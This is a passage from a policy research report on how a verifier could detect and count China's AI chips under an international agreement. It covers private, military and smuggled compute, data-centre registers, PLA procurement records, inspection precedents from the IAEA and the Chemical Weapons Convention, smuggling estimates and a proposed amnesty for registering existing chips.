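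Power records are most useful alongside images, because the two methods fail for different reasons. A large, constant load at an address with no known factory would justify examining the site more closely in overhead images. The records are hard to get because state-owned companies run nearly all of China's grid. A foreign verifier would see only what the government released, unless the agreement gave inspectors direct access.

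Supplier records can reveal a data centre before it opens, because building one involves contracts for land, construction, transformers, generators and cooling as well as chips. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the American business-intelligence company Strider and the think tank SCSP, identified 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres. It also cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute that counted more than 250 AI data centres, built or announced, by mid-2024. Each supplier's accounts could point to a site missing from a declaration.

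These records are better at showing who bought something than where it went. A chip maker might know that a cloud company took 20,000 accelerators without knowing which of its buildings received them. A small cluster also needs fewer contracts, and its suppliers may sell the same equipment to thousands of other customers.

### Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to evidence from people. They propose six separate ways to verify an agreement. Three rely on devices built into or attached to chips, and these devices can only monitor chips the verifier already knows about. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, all of which could also help find undeclared sites.

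The main advantage of whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence gathering is that governments could start using them soon, while the devices need years of development. Intelligence agencies already work without the other side's consent, and can combine informants with intercepted communications. Baker and colleagues are uncertain how effective any of the three would be. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie.

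Large data-centre projects involve many people. Tan and colleagues cite a local report of nearly 30,000 construction workers on 22 projects in one industrial zone in Ulanqab, an average of almost 1,400 each. Most of them would not know what chips a building was for or whether China had declared it, but engineers, chip installers and managers might. A cluster of a few hundred chips could have only a handful of people in those roles.

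Human sources have already revealed Chinese compute that no satellite could have shown. In the report that TechNode relayed, unnamed sources revealed DeepSeek's planned cluster in Inner Mongolia a year or more before the site was due to open. A leaked transcript revealed the company's existing Huawei chips. These leaks were about lawful business plans, but an employee who told a foreign government about a secret state cluster could face prosecution for espionage.

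Baker and colleagues therefore suggest narrow, non-public reporting channels. An agreement could require China to make it legal to report undeclared chips to an international inspectorate, but employees might not trust that promise. An intelligence agency that finds undeclared chips may be unable to show its evidence without exposing its source. The accused government can then dismiss the claim, and a third country has no way to judge who is right.

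### How much open research has located

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, which total 20.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The percentage seems to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which counted 2.5 million H100e out of roughly 15 million. All 13 sites in that count were in the United States, so the percentage doesn't show how many Chinese chips outsiders could find.

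Coverage has since risen quickly, from 26% in March 2026 to 46% by 3 December, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79% for the December figure. In September it was 44% across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Most of the chips still missing are probably not secret. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and says that many smaller ones, below 100 megawatts, could add up to a lot of compute. The rise shows how much a small research group can find with public sources when owners aren't trying to hide their sites.

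Researchers have located a smaller share of China's compute. Horinger, the VNET campus and Alibaba's site at Zhangbei hold about 236,000 H100e, using the lower estimate for Zhangbei. If Wuhu is about as large as Horinger, the four sites hold around 317,000. China's official total for July 2026 equals about 2.5 million H100e if officials counted 16-bit operations, so the four sites would account for about 13% of it. Counting smaller known sites would raise the share somewhat, but most Chinese AI chips are in places that public research has not identified.

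Tracing chips to owners has gone further worldwide. Of the 20.2 million H100e, Epoch AI linked 15.7 million, or 78%, to a named company. Another 3.36 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. The remaining 1.12 million were in the category "China", which Epoch AI's *FAQ* defines as all sales to Chinese companies through official channels. The category doesn't show which of those companies own the chips or where the chips are. Epoch AI counts smuggled chips separately.

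The 78% therefore can't be used to judge how well outsiders could trace Chinese chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use the worldwide figures to estimate that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for, which would be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The same reasoning gives a much weaker limit for China, because the dataset lists no owner for any of the 1.12 million, and smuggled chips add to that number. A verifier would need sales records from Huawei, Nvidia and the smaller chip makers, broken down by customer, to do for China what Epoch AI has done for Google or Microsoft.

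### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq shows what can happen when inspectors check only what a government declares. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors checked its declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad, about twice a year. As late as November 1990, they confirmed that all the declared highly enriched uranium was still there.

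After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, a UN Security Council resolution of April 1991 gave inspectors much wider access. They found a large programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings outside the regular inspections. Iraq's declaration had been correct about the material it listed but badly incomplete.

National intelligence had missed most of the programme too. American planners began the air war in January 1991 with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later found more than twenty. Defectors provided important leads in 1991 and again in 1995. Intelligence can also produce false alarms. Before the 2003 invasion, the American and British governments wrongly said that Iraq had active weapons programmes. IAEA inspectors, who had returned to the country by then, had reported no evidence of a revived nuclear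 programme.

After the discoveries of 1991, the IAEA's governing board reaffirmed in 1992 that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared sites, and told states to report new nuclear facilities as soon as they decided to build them. When the agency asked for such an inspection in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. Because inspectors used this right of access only in a crisis, a state could too easily treat a request as an accusation.

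In 1997, the board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing inspection agreements. It made three main changes:

- States report far more than their nuclear material, including uranium mines, relevant research, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and the use of every building on a nuclear site.
- Inspectors can visit places beyond the declared material, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting.
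- Inspectors can take samples of dust, soil and water at the places they visit, in which a laboratory may find traces of undeclared work.

The wider reports let the IAEA check whether a country's declarations are consistent. For example, if a factory makes centrifuge parts for no declared plant, inspectors have reason to ask about it even if all the declared uranium is in place. An AI agreement could similarly require reports on data-centre construction, large power connections and sales of cooling equipment. If the construction reports included a 20-megawatt building for which no chips had been declared, inspectors could ask to see inside.

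Short-notice visits would help verify compliance with either standard. If China declared only its largest clusters, inspectors who entered a suspicious building would need to establish whether it held more chips than the threshold. If China declared all its AI chips, they could check serial numbers against the register, and a few unregistered chips would prove a violation. In both cases, inspectors would first need a reason to choose that building out of millions.

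Inspectors can sample a building for uranium particles years after enrichment took place there. Training a model leaves no comparable residue, so inspectors would have to find the chips while they were still in the building, or rely on records and witnesses.

More than 140 states have an Additional Protocol in force, including the United States and China. As nuclear-armed states, neither accepted the full obligations. The American version lets the government exclude activities and places that matter to national security, and China's mainly covers its nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons. An AI agreement with short-notice inspections would therefore require China to grant a kind of access that the IAEA doesn't have under China's protocol.

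## Private and military compute inside China

The access a verifier would need depends partly on who holds the chips. Companies probably use most of China's AI compute, and the government already collects a lot of information about their data centres. The armed forces seem to hold much less, but almost nobody outside them knows the amount.

### How much is private

No public count divides China's chips by owner. Worldwide, companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues, but three-quarters of the performance in their data was in the United States. The best evidence for China covers how chips are used rather than who owns them. ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino estimates that 237,000 H100e are running inference at any moment, including 45,000 for surveillance, industrial systems and work connected with the military. The other 81%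 runs chatbots, business software, video feeds and other mostly commercial services. Corvino is less confident in the 45,000 than in any of his other figures. For training, he places ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent in the top tier, with ten mid-sized developers and five state or military-adjacent organisations below them.

These companies can rent chips from the state telecoms groups instead of owning them, but they still spend heavily. Tencent's capital expenditure was 79.2 billion yuan (about $11 billion) in 2025 and 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, according to China Securities Journal. Tencent spent less than it planned in 2025 because it couldn't get enough chips.

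### What Beijing already knows

A Chinese company that wants to build a data centre must first file the project with local planners, giving the investor, site, planned size and cost. If the project will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, a steady load of about 570 kilowatts, it also needs an energy review.

Officials also track computing centres once they are running. In January 2025, Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission, acting on an industry ministry instruction, told companies to enter every computing centre above 100 standard racks in a national register. A standard rack counts as 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips, draws about 550 kilowatts on Cunningham's figures, so a company with even one (about 290 H100e) would have to register.

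The planning agency, the industry ministry and the National Data Administration then ran a national compute census, which resembles the baseline declaration that an inventory would need. Shanghai's notice set a single reference time, midnight at the end of 31 March 2025. It covered sites that companies had built, were building or planned to build. Telecoms, data-centre and cloud companies had to report the number of chips, the share made in China and the share of racks in use. Each company was responsible for its figures and could not normally change them after submitting them.

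Officials also visit some computing facilities. Shanghai's energy inspection plan, *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2026), covers those with 800 or more standard racks. An annex, *上海市2026年度重点行业领域节能监察单位名单* (2026), names the sites, including a Tencent AI computing centre. The inspectors check power use and the efficiency of equipment such as transformers and fans, so they have no particular reason to count chips.

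The table converts each minimum size into H100e, using one kilowatt per H100e for Nvidia's H100 and 2.1 for Huawei's chips at Horinger.

| Source | Smallest site covered | In H100e | What officials learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project filing | Any new data centre | – | Investor, site, planned size, cost |
| Energy review | About 570 kW | 270–570 | Expected power use and efficiency |
| National register | 250 kW | 120–250 | Capacity of each site |
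| 2025 census | None stated | – | Number of chips, share made in China, share of racks in use |
| Shanghai energy inspections | 2,000 kW | 950–2,000 | Actual power use |

A cluster of 10,000 H100e draws between 10 and 21 megawatts, which is 40 to 84 times the minimum for the national register. Beijing should therefore already know about nearly every private site that a largest-cluster declaration would cover. This would help a foreign verifier even without access to the register, because China could hardly claim that it had left a large private cluster off its declaration by mistake.

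Officials know less about individual chips. The items in the Shanghai census notice don't include serial numbers or customers. Power data can't supply this information either, because ordinary servers use most of the electricity. Chinese computing centres used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an average of 19.4 gigawatts, according to the National Energy Administration's 2026 report on AI and energy. If each of the roughly 4.8 million accelerators in China drew a kilowatt, together they would account for only about a quarter of that.

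The national computing network doesn't fill the gap either. The industry ministry planned to connect the "public" compute of leading companies by 2026 and of the whole country by 2028, where "public" apparently means capacity offered to outside users. In Shanghai, suppliers apply to join the city's scheduling platform, and only those that join have to report the type and scale of their compute to it, according to the city data bureau's 2026 call for partners. A January 2026 notice from the industry ministry goes further, requiring automated monitoring of all 31 provinces and of "key" computing companies by the end of the year, but smaller companies could still escape direct monitoring.

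Beijing also influences which chips companies buy. In March 2026, Nvidia restarted production of H200 chips after Chinese companies ordered them, and Tencent signalled that it would buy some. Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026) links the subsequent lack of imports to the government's push for domestic technology. To steer purchases this way, officials need to know about large orders before delivery, at least for chips that companies import openly.

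### What a company would have to reveal

A company declaring its largest clusters would give the location, chip count and operator of a few sites. The Chinese government already has most of this information on file, but companies would object to sharing it with Washington, and even more to competitors seeing it.

DeepSeek's leaked investor meeting shows how much a competitor can learn from a single chip count. Liang Wenfeng reportedly mentioned 16,000 Huawei chips, from which Cunningham estimated that DeepSeek could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with its larger V4 model, or 11 to 17 trillion if it mostly ran the smaller one. He estimated demand from paying customers at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. A competitor could therefore judge roughly how much spare capacity DeepSeek had and which of its models it had enough compute to promote. After the transcript spread, Bloomberg reported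 that DeepSeek had paused its next fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated to see private discussions made public.

Companies also have reasons to understate their compute. Corvino raised DeepSeek's published training time for V3 by half because he thinks Chinese developers want to look efficient and avoid attention from American export-control officials. Lying in a treaty declaration would at least carry a penalty, unlike lying in a technical paper.

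A complete inventory would reveal far more. With eight chips to a server, 4.8 million accelerators would fill 600,000 servers, and owners would have to report each one, including those in storage. An inventory would reveal that a company with 10,000 new chips in a warehouse was about to expand, while a largest-cluster declaration would omit those chips because they aren't yet a cluster. An inventory would also show which chips a company was retiring and which supplier it had begun to favour.

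Cryptography could limit the exposure. A company would give the verifier a short code computed from each entry in its inventory. Nobody could work out the entry from its code, but the code would no longer match if the company later changed the entry. Inspectors would choose codes at random, and the company would disclose only the matching entries. In the earlier example, 299 checks were enough to detect a 1% rate of false entries with 95% confidence, so nearly all of the 4.8 million entries could stay secret. Like any check based on the register, this one would miss any chip that has no entry.

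### Leased chips and split ownership

One company may own the building that houses an accelerator, another may own the chip itself, a third may sell computing time on it, and a fourth may use it to train a model. On Shanghai's inspection list, the Tencent centre appears under a company called Shanghai Longrui, and data centres run by GDS, a large commercial landlord, appear under several subsidiaries. A landlord knows how much power a tenant uses but may not know which chips the tenant has installed.

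If an agreement required only owners to report, the operator of a leased cluster might report nothing. If it required everyone involved to report, the same chips could appear four times. The simplest solution is to require the operator to report the chips and the owner to confirm the entry. This would work for both standards, but an inventory of all chips would need it for thousands of small leases.

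Customers who rent from several suppliers are harder to track. Fang Lei, whose company Jiuzhang sells computing time, told China Securities Journal that a model developer could buy capacity from Jiuzhang and other suppliers and combine it over a fast network. He expects customers to build their own systems for dividing work among suppliers. An inventory would list the chips under their owners without showing that one developer was using them together. A largest-cluster declaration might omit them if each supplier's share was below the threshold.

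Shareholdings complicate any rule that adds together the clusters one organisation controls. WireScreen (2026), a corporate-intelligence company, found that Tencent had invested in all five of China's leading AI start-ups and Alibaba in three, though both companies train competing models. Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder in one of these start-ups, MiniMax, with 12.6%. WireScreen also traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies, none of which appears on the company's register of direct shareholders.

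If a 10% stake counted as control, Alibaba would have to report MiniMax's clusters as well as its own. Requiring a majority stake would avoid that, but could leave out a company that directs another's computing through a contract. A better test would be who controls what the chips do, although outsiders can look up shareholdings more easily than contracts.

### Military purchases on the public record

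The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its requests to suppliers, and researchers have collected thousands of them. The requested hardware is mostly modest. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a PLA laboratory that asked in May 2025 for sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would allow at an unmonitored site. The laboratory wanted them for research on radar and infrared signatures, using models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Another unit asked for a server with H20s to run simulations.

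WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives many more examples, drawn from more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of these records name a specific accelerator. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The buyers include every major branch of the PLA. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* adds that some buyers are units working on war games and simulations of nuclear explosions.

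In the largest contract, the National University of Defense Technology bought a 474-node cluster for 396 million yuan, or about $55 million. Tencent's capital expenditure for 2025 was 200 times that amount. WireScreen's summary doesn't give the number of chips, but at roughly $31,000 per H100, the whole sum would buy about 1,800, with nothing left for networking or storage. The cluster would therefore probably fall below a reporting threshold of 10,000 H100e, but might exceed one of 1,000.

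Universities and research institutes make even smaller purchases. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth $1.7 million. Four were A100s for an institute belonging to the industry ministry. Some of the universities have ties to the defence industry, so an agreement that treated military chips separately would need a rule for whether such owners' chips count as military.

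This evidence is of very little use for estimating the total. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* points out that WireScreen's records don't show whether the controlled chips ever reached the military. Some tenders failed. Many other PLA requests require Chinese technology, so a count of Nvidia chips would leave out an unknown number of Ascend chips.

The published requests are also a biased sample. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 of them from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. The PLA published them largely to attract companies that had not worked with it before, and they include no major weapons systems. The PLA evidently buys its most important equipment in other ways, so a large classified cluster would probably be absent from the requests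 too. McFaul and Bresnick therefore say that their data can't show how many American chips the PLA uses.

The best reason to think that military clusters are smaller than commercial ones is indirect. The PLA doesn't need a cluster large enough to train its own models if it can use DeepSeek's. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, commercial developers train China's most capable models, and the PLA then adapts them. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes a wider policy of drawing on civilian AI. An agreement that stopped companies from training stronger models would give the PLA more reason to train them itself, and it might then need larger clusters.

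The PLA also rents GPU time. Its logistics force agreed to buy 20 million yuan of it from Paratera, a listed Chinese company, according to WireScreen. The chips stay in a civilian data centre, and the military sends its computing jobs there. They would be recorded as ordinary commercial chips under either standard.

### Exempting the armed forces

If China declares only its largest clusters, military chips in small systems cause little trouble, because China wouldn't have to report them. Under a full inventory of its AI chips, China would have to list the sixteen H100s and say which laboratory had them, unless the agreement exempted them.

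Harack and colleagues describe the underlying conflict as a trade-off between transparency and security. A state may believe that the openness needed to prove compliance would make it less safe. In their verification plans, they assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover that work too.

An exemption for military compute would be easy to agree on but very hard to check. If it covered everything the PLA used, a commercial data centre could become exempt by accepting military work, as Paratera has. If it covered everything on military land, one building on a base could hold any number of undeclared chips. The exemption would leave a serious gap in a largest-cluster declaration, because a government planning a forbidden run would prefer a secure site.

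For an inventory, the parties could reduce the gap left by exemptions by requiring one total for all exempt chips, without locations. Nuclear safeguards have a similar arrangement. A country without nuclear weapons may withdraw material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as fuel for a submarine, but it must keep the International Atomic Energy Agency informed of the total quantity and composition. No country has yet used this provision, so nobody knows how well it would work.

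If China declared a total for its exempt chips, the verifier could include it when comparing declared chips with production and imports. Suppose China declared 1.74 million H100e of civilian chips and 60,000 of military ones. The sum would match the estimated stock of 1.8 million, but the verifier couldn't tell whether the military had all 60,000, or had 20,000 while the other 40,000 were missing from civilian records. Even if the military figure was accurate, 60,000 H100e in one place would be enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in about 120 days, in 8-bit at 40% utilisation. The parties would therefore need to cap the size of each exempt site as well as the total, and checking that cap would again require some access.

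### Inspecting a sensitive site

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which both China and the United States have joined, has rules for such access. Any member may request a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory. The host cannot simply declare a military base off limits, but it can negotiate what inspectors see under a procedure called managed access. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and allow only individual inspectors into sensitive areas. It may also ask inspectors to choose a set number of rooms or buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation.

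These rules would need changes for AI because they let a host cover computers, which chemical inspectors don't need to see but AI inspectors would have to count. A workable version would leave the accelerators and their serial numbers visible and hide screens, data and any weapons nearby. If a tenth of the entries for a hall of several hundred racks were false, inspectors who checked 29 racks at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry.

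Checking that a site is below a threshold could be much less intrusive, because inspectors could examine the building's transformers and cooling equipment without entering the computer room. A building with a power supply of only 2 megawatts can't run 10,000 H100e, which would need about 10 megawatts with H100s and several megawatts even with newer Nvidia chips. A large base uses electricity for many other things, so inspectors would have to check the supply to that building rather than to the whole base.

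The convention also allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site. This may be acceptable for chemicals, which can leave traces. A cluster of 10,000 H100e would also be hard to hide or move in that time, but the delay would make a check on a few individual chips almost worthless. No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, so the procedure has not had a real test.

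Governments could avoid much of this difficulty by choosing sites carefully. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in military facilities, and Harack and colleagues list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites as a best practice. Inspectors could then count chips without walking past missiles or communications centres. The Paratera contract suggests that the PLA can already do some of its work in data centres outside military facilities, though it would be much less willing to send its most secret data to a building that foreigners visit.

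The United States would face the same demands, and a largest-cluster declaration might affect its military sites first. El Capitan, a supercomputer that the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses for nuclear-weapons simulations, has about 44,000 AMD accelerators, each roughly as fast as an H100 in 8-bit operations. Its size is public, so declaring it would reveal little, but verifying the entry could mean letting Chinese inspectors into a nuclear-weapons laboratory. The 1998 US law that implements the chemical treaty lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. China would expect the same right under an AI agreement, and if both sides had it, either could refuse managed access at the sites where it mattered most.

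American companies would be no happier than Chinese ones about disclosing information on their compute. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their compute served companies based in China, and none would answer.

### Verdicts on the two standards

China could declare its largest private clusters within months, because its officials already collect most of the necessary information and only a few companies would have to reveal anything new. The main weakness of this declaration is capacity that one customer rents from several suppliers, so a separate rule should require large customers to be reported. A complete inventory of private chips is also feasible, and the 2025 census is a real start. The inventory would take much longer because companies would have to add serial numbers, settle who reports leased machines and keep the records current. Trade secrecy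 is a good reason to restrict who sees the entries, but it doesn't justify abandoning the inventory.

For military compute, a largest-cluster declaration is better than a complete inventory, provided that it allows no exemption above the threshold. It would not cover most small systems, and inspectors could often rule out a large one by checking the power supply. A complete inventory would probably have to list military chips as a single total that nobody could verify. That would still be better than no figure, but a cautious verifier would have to assume that all of that compute might be available for a forbidden run.

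## Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are harder for Beijing to count than private or military ones, because their owners and suppliers have strong reasons to keep them off any list. Here "smuggled" means brought into China in violation of American export controls, which have covered Nvidia's best chips since October 2022. It doesn't include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is usually legal.

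### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that 660,000 H100e of chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's compute at the central estimate and most of it at the top of the interval.

A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the flow at both ends. The first half of the estimate, diversion, starts with indictments and investigative journalism. The public cases from 2024 and 2025 add up to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduces this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then divides it by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that comes to light:

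> smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate

Two cases account for nine-tenths of the alleged compute. One involves servers from the American company Supermicro (141,000 H100e), and the other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore (111,000 H100e). Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro chips reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing ones. The midpoints of those ranges, plus the smaller cases, come to about 191,000 H100e. Taking off another 20% for errors in reporting leaves 153,000. The result then depends almost entirely on the detection rate:

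| Detection rate | Smuggled compute (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation, which varies all of these inputs at once, gives much the same range for diversion: 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 530,000. Nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch AI's median of 25% rests partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators detect about a quarter and a third of cases, respectively. Epoch AI expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is a good reason to doubt a rate of 1%, but it is little help in deciding between 10% and 80%.

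The second half of the estimate, which covers resale, multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. If 75 sellers each sold 2,000 chips a year, they would sell 150,000 in total. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would raise the total to 183,000. The inputs are very uncertain, and for 2024 the simulation's inputs range from 38 to 150 sellers and from 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The median estimate for this half is 700,000 H100e over the two years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

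Epoch AI gives the diversion estimate more weight than the resale estimate when it combines them, but the combined median is closer to the resale figure because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging random draws from them pushes the median up. Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only if the two estimates are independent. But they share some evidence, since some of the same brokers appear in both and some of the chips on sale in China may have come from the Supermicro scheme. The published interval is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

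### Other estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already tried to measure the resale market. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers who gave their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per listing for whole servers and 400 for single cards. That implied about 100,000 H100s on sale in December 2024, though CNAS considered the data patchy and likely unreliable. ChinaTalk used the CNAS estimate for 2024 as the starting point for its own 2025 estimate. The table gives medians, so the years don't add up exactly to the totals.

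| Period | Earlier estimate | Chips | H100e | Epoch AI, chips | Epoch AI, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | Combined | 378,000 | 452,000 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47% higher in H100e. Most of the disagreement is about which models were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, while ChinaTalk assumes more of the older H100s. The two totals' rough agreement on the number of chips is only weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method for resale.

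Trade statistics are a more independent check. In September 2026, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in Epoch AI's list of cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100e.

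The gap may have an innocent explanation. Countries' customs records often differ on goods that pass through a third country, and the totals don't show which servers held restricted chips. But if the servers were smuggled, Chinese customs recorded many of them on arrival, which is plausible because, as Epoch AI notes, selling these chips is legal inside China. Beijing might then be able to find much of the smuggled stock in its own records.

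### Cases since the estimate

The evidence on Megaspeed has changed since April. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but an Nvidia audit found only about 86,000 of them. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since visited more warehouses and now says it has identified "substantially" all of the chips. But two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

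At a 25% detection rate, the rough estimate above would fall from 610,000 H100e to about 430,000 if none of Megaspeed's chips went to China. However, Grunewald cites an account from two unnamed people that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange the movement of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is about 1.5 times as many as in all of Epoch AI's cases combined, though it is unclear how much the two counts overlap.

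US authorities confirmed on 17 November that they were conducting a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) noted that no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November.

Other recent cases are smaller. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over 130 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). At eight chips each, the servers would amount to about 2,400 H100e. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a Californian company owner over servers worth more than $300 million, or roughly 17,000 H100e at the prices in the Supermicro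 case. Malaysia seized 30 AI servers in October, but Popular AI's *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (2026) notes that officials have not named the chips or their destination. More prosecutions could mean more smuggling or better detection, so the cases don't show how much compute reached China in 2026.

### Where the chips are

Most documented sales are small. Journalists who interviewed sellers in 2024 heard of orders for 200 or 300 chips, and of one for 2,000. The two largest brokers in Epoch AI's list handled 2,400 and 4,800 chips. C4ADS (2026) traced 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China worth $13.4 million, an average of $268,000, or about the price of one server. A buyer on this scale would hold far less than 10,000 H100e unless it bought repeatedly.

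The Supermicro case is the obvious exception. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 over the diversion of $2.5 billion of servers. Epoch AI puts the whole scheme at 141,000 H100e, well above the 81,000 at Huawei's Horinger site. A single cluster of 141,000 H100e could repeat Grok 4's training run in about seven weeks, in 8-bit at 40% utilisation.

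The amount that demonstrably reached China is smaller. Prosecutors specifically allege that servers worth $510 million, or about 29,000 H100e, arrived in April and May 2025. They also say that most of the servers went to China. If half of the total did, that would be about 70,000 H100e, slightly less than Horinger.

No public evidence shows that these chips are in one cluster. Prosecutors describe a network of brokers, which suggests many buyers, although several brokers could have supplied the same buyer. Grunewald reports that the servers would need more than 100 megawatts, so a single site holding them all would be large enough to see in satellite images. Nobody has reported such a site, but public researchers have located only a small share of China's compute.

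There are signs that some restricted chips reach leading developers. According to financing filings cited by Grunewald, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, but Moonshot disputes the filings. In November, researchers reported finding traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). The models' developers could have rented those chips in another country. The plan for 115,000 restricted chips in Xinjiang and Qinghai shows that some companies hoped to gather them in large numbers, but it isn't evidence that they succeeded.

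A verifier should therefore treat most smuggled chips as scattered, while allowing for one or two clusters in the tens of thousands of H100e.

### Why owners would stay silent

An entry in a Chinese declaration could start an American criminal case. Listing a B200, which is faster than any Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence, would come close to admitting that someone had broken American law. Nvidia could use the serial number to look up the first buyer, and investigators could trace the chip from there. Hart (2026), in *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges*, puts the maximum prison sentence at 20 years. American courts may be unable to reach a Chinese owner, but the Commerce Department can cut the owner off from American technology, and the owner's suppliers may live in countries that would arrest them.

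The owner would run this risk for no benefit, so Chinese companies might hide chips from their own government if they knew it would pass the list to Washington. China's declaration could then be badly incomplete even if Beijing acted in good faith. If half of the smuggled compute in Epoch AI's median estimate stayed off the list, 330,000 H100e would be missing, more than three times the 90,000 missing from an inventory with a 5% error. The missing chips would also include many of the fastest in China.

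Full honesty might not help China either. If the true amount was 300,000 H100e and every owner registered, a verifier who expected 660,000 would suspect that more than half was still hidden. China would have exposed its companies and still be accused of cheating.

### An amnesty for existing chips

The parties could remove much of the risk by promising not to punish owners who register. A clause might read:

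> A party may register an accelerator that was on its territory before the baseline date without naming its supplier or earlier owners. No party shall use an entry to investigate or penalise anyone for exporting, selling or buying the chip. This protection does not cover chips still unregistered six months after the agreement takes effect.

The main argument for an amnesty is that a limit on AI development depends on where chips are and what they can do, regardless of how they got there. The United States would also give up less than it seems to, because if investigators detect only a quarter of smuggling, as Epoch AI's median assumption has it, they will never bring a case over most of these chips. A deadline would give owners a reason to come forward, since keeping an unregistered chip after it would be riskier than keeping a registered one.

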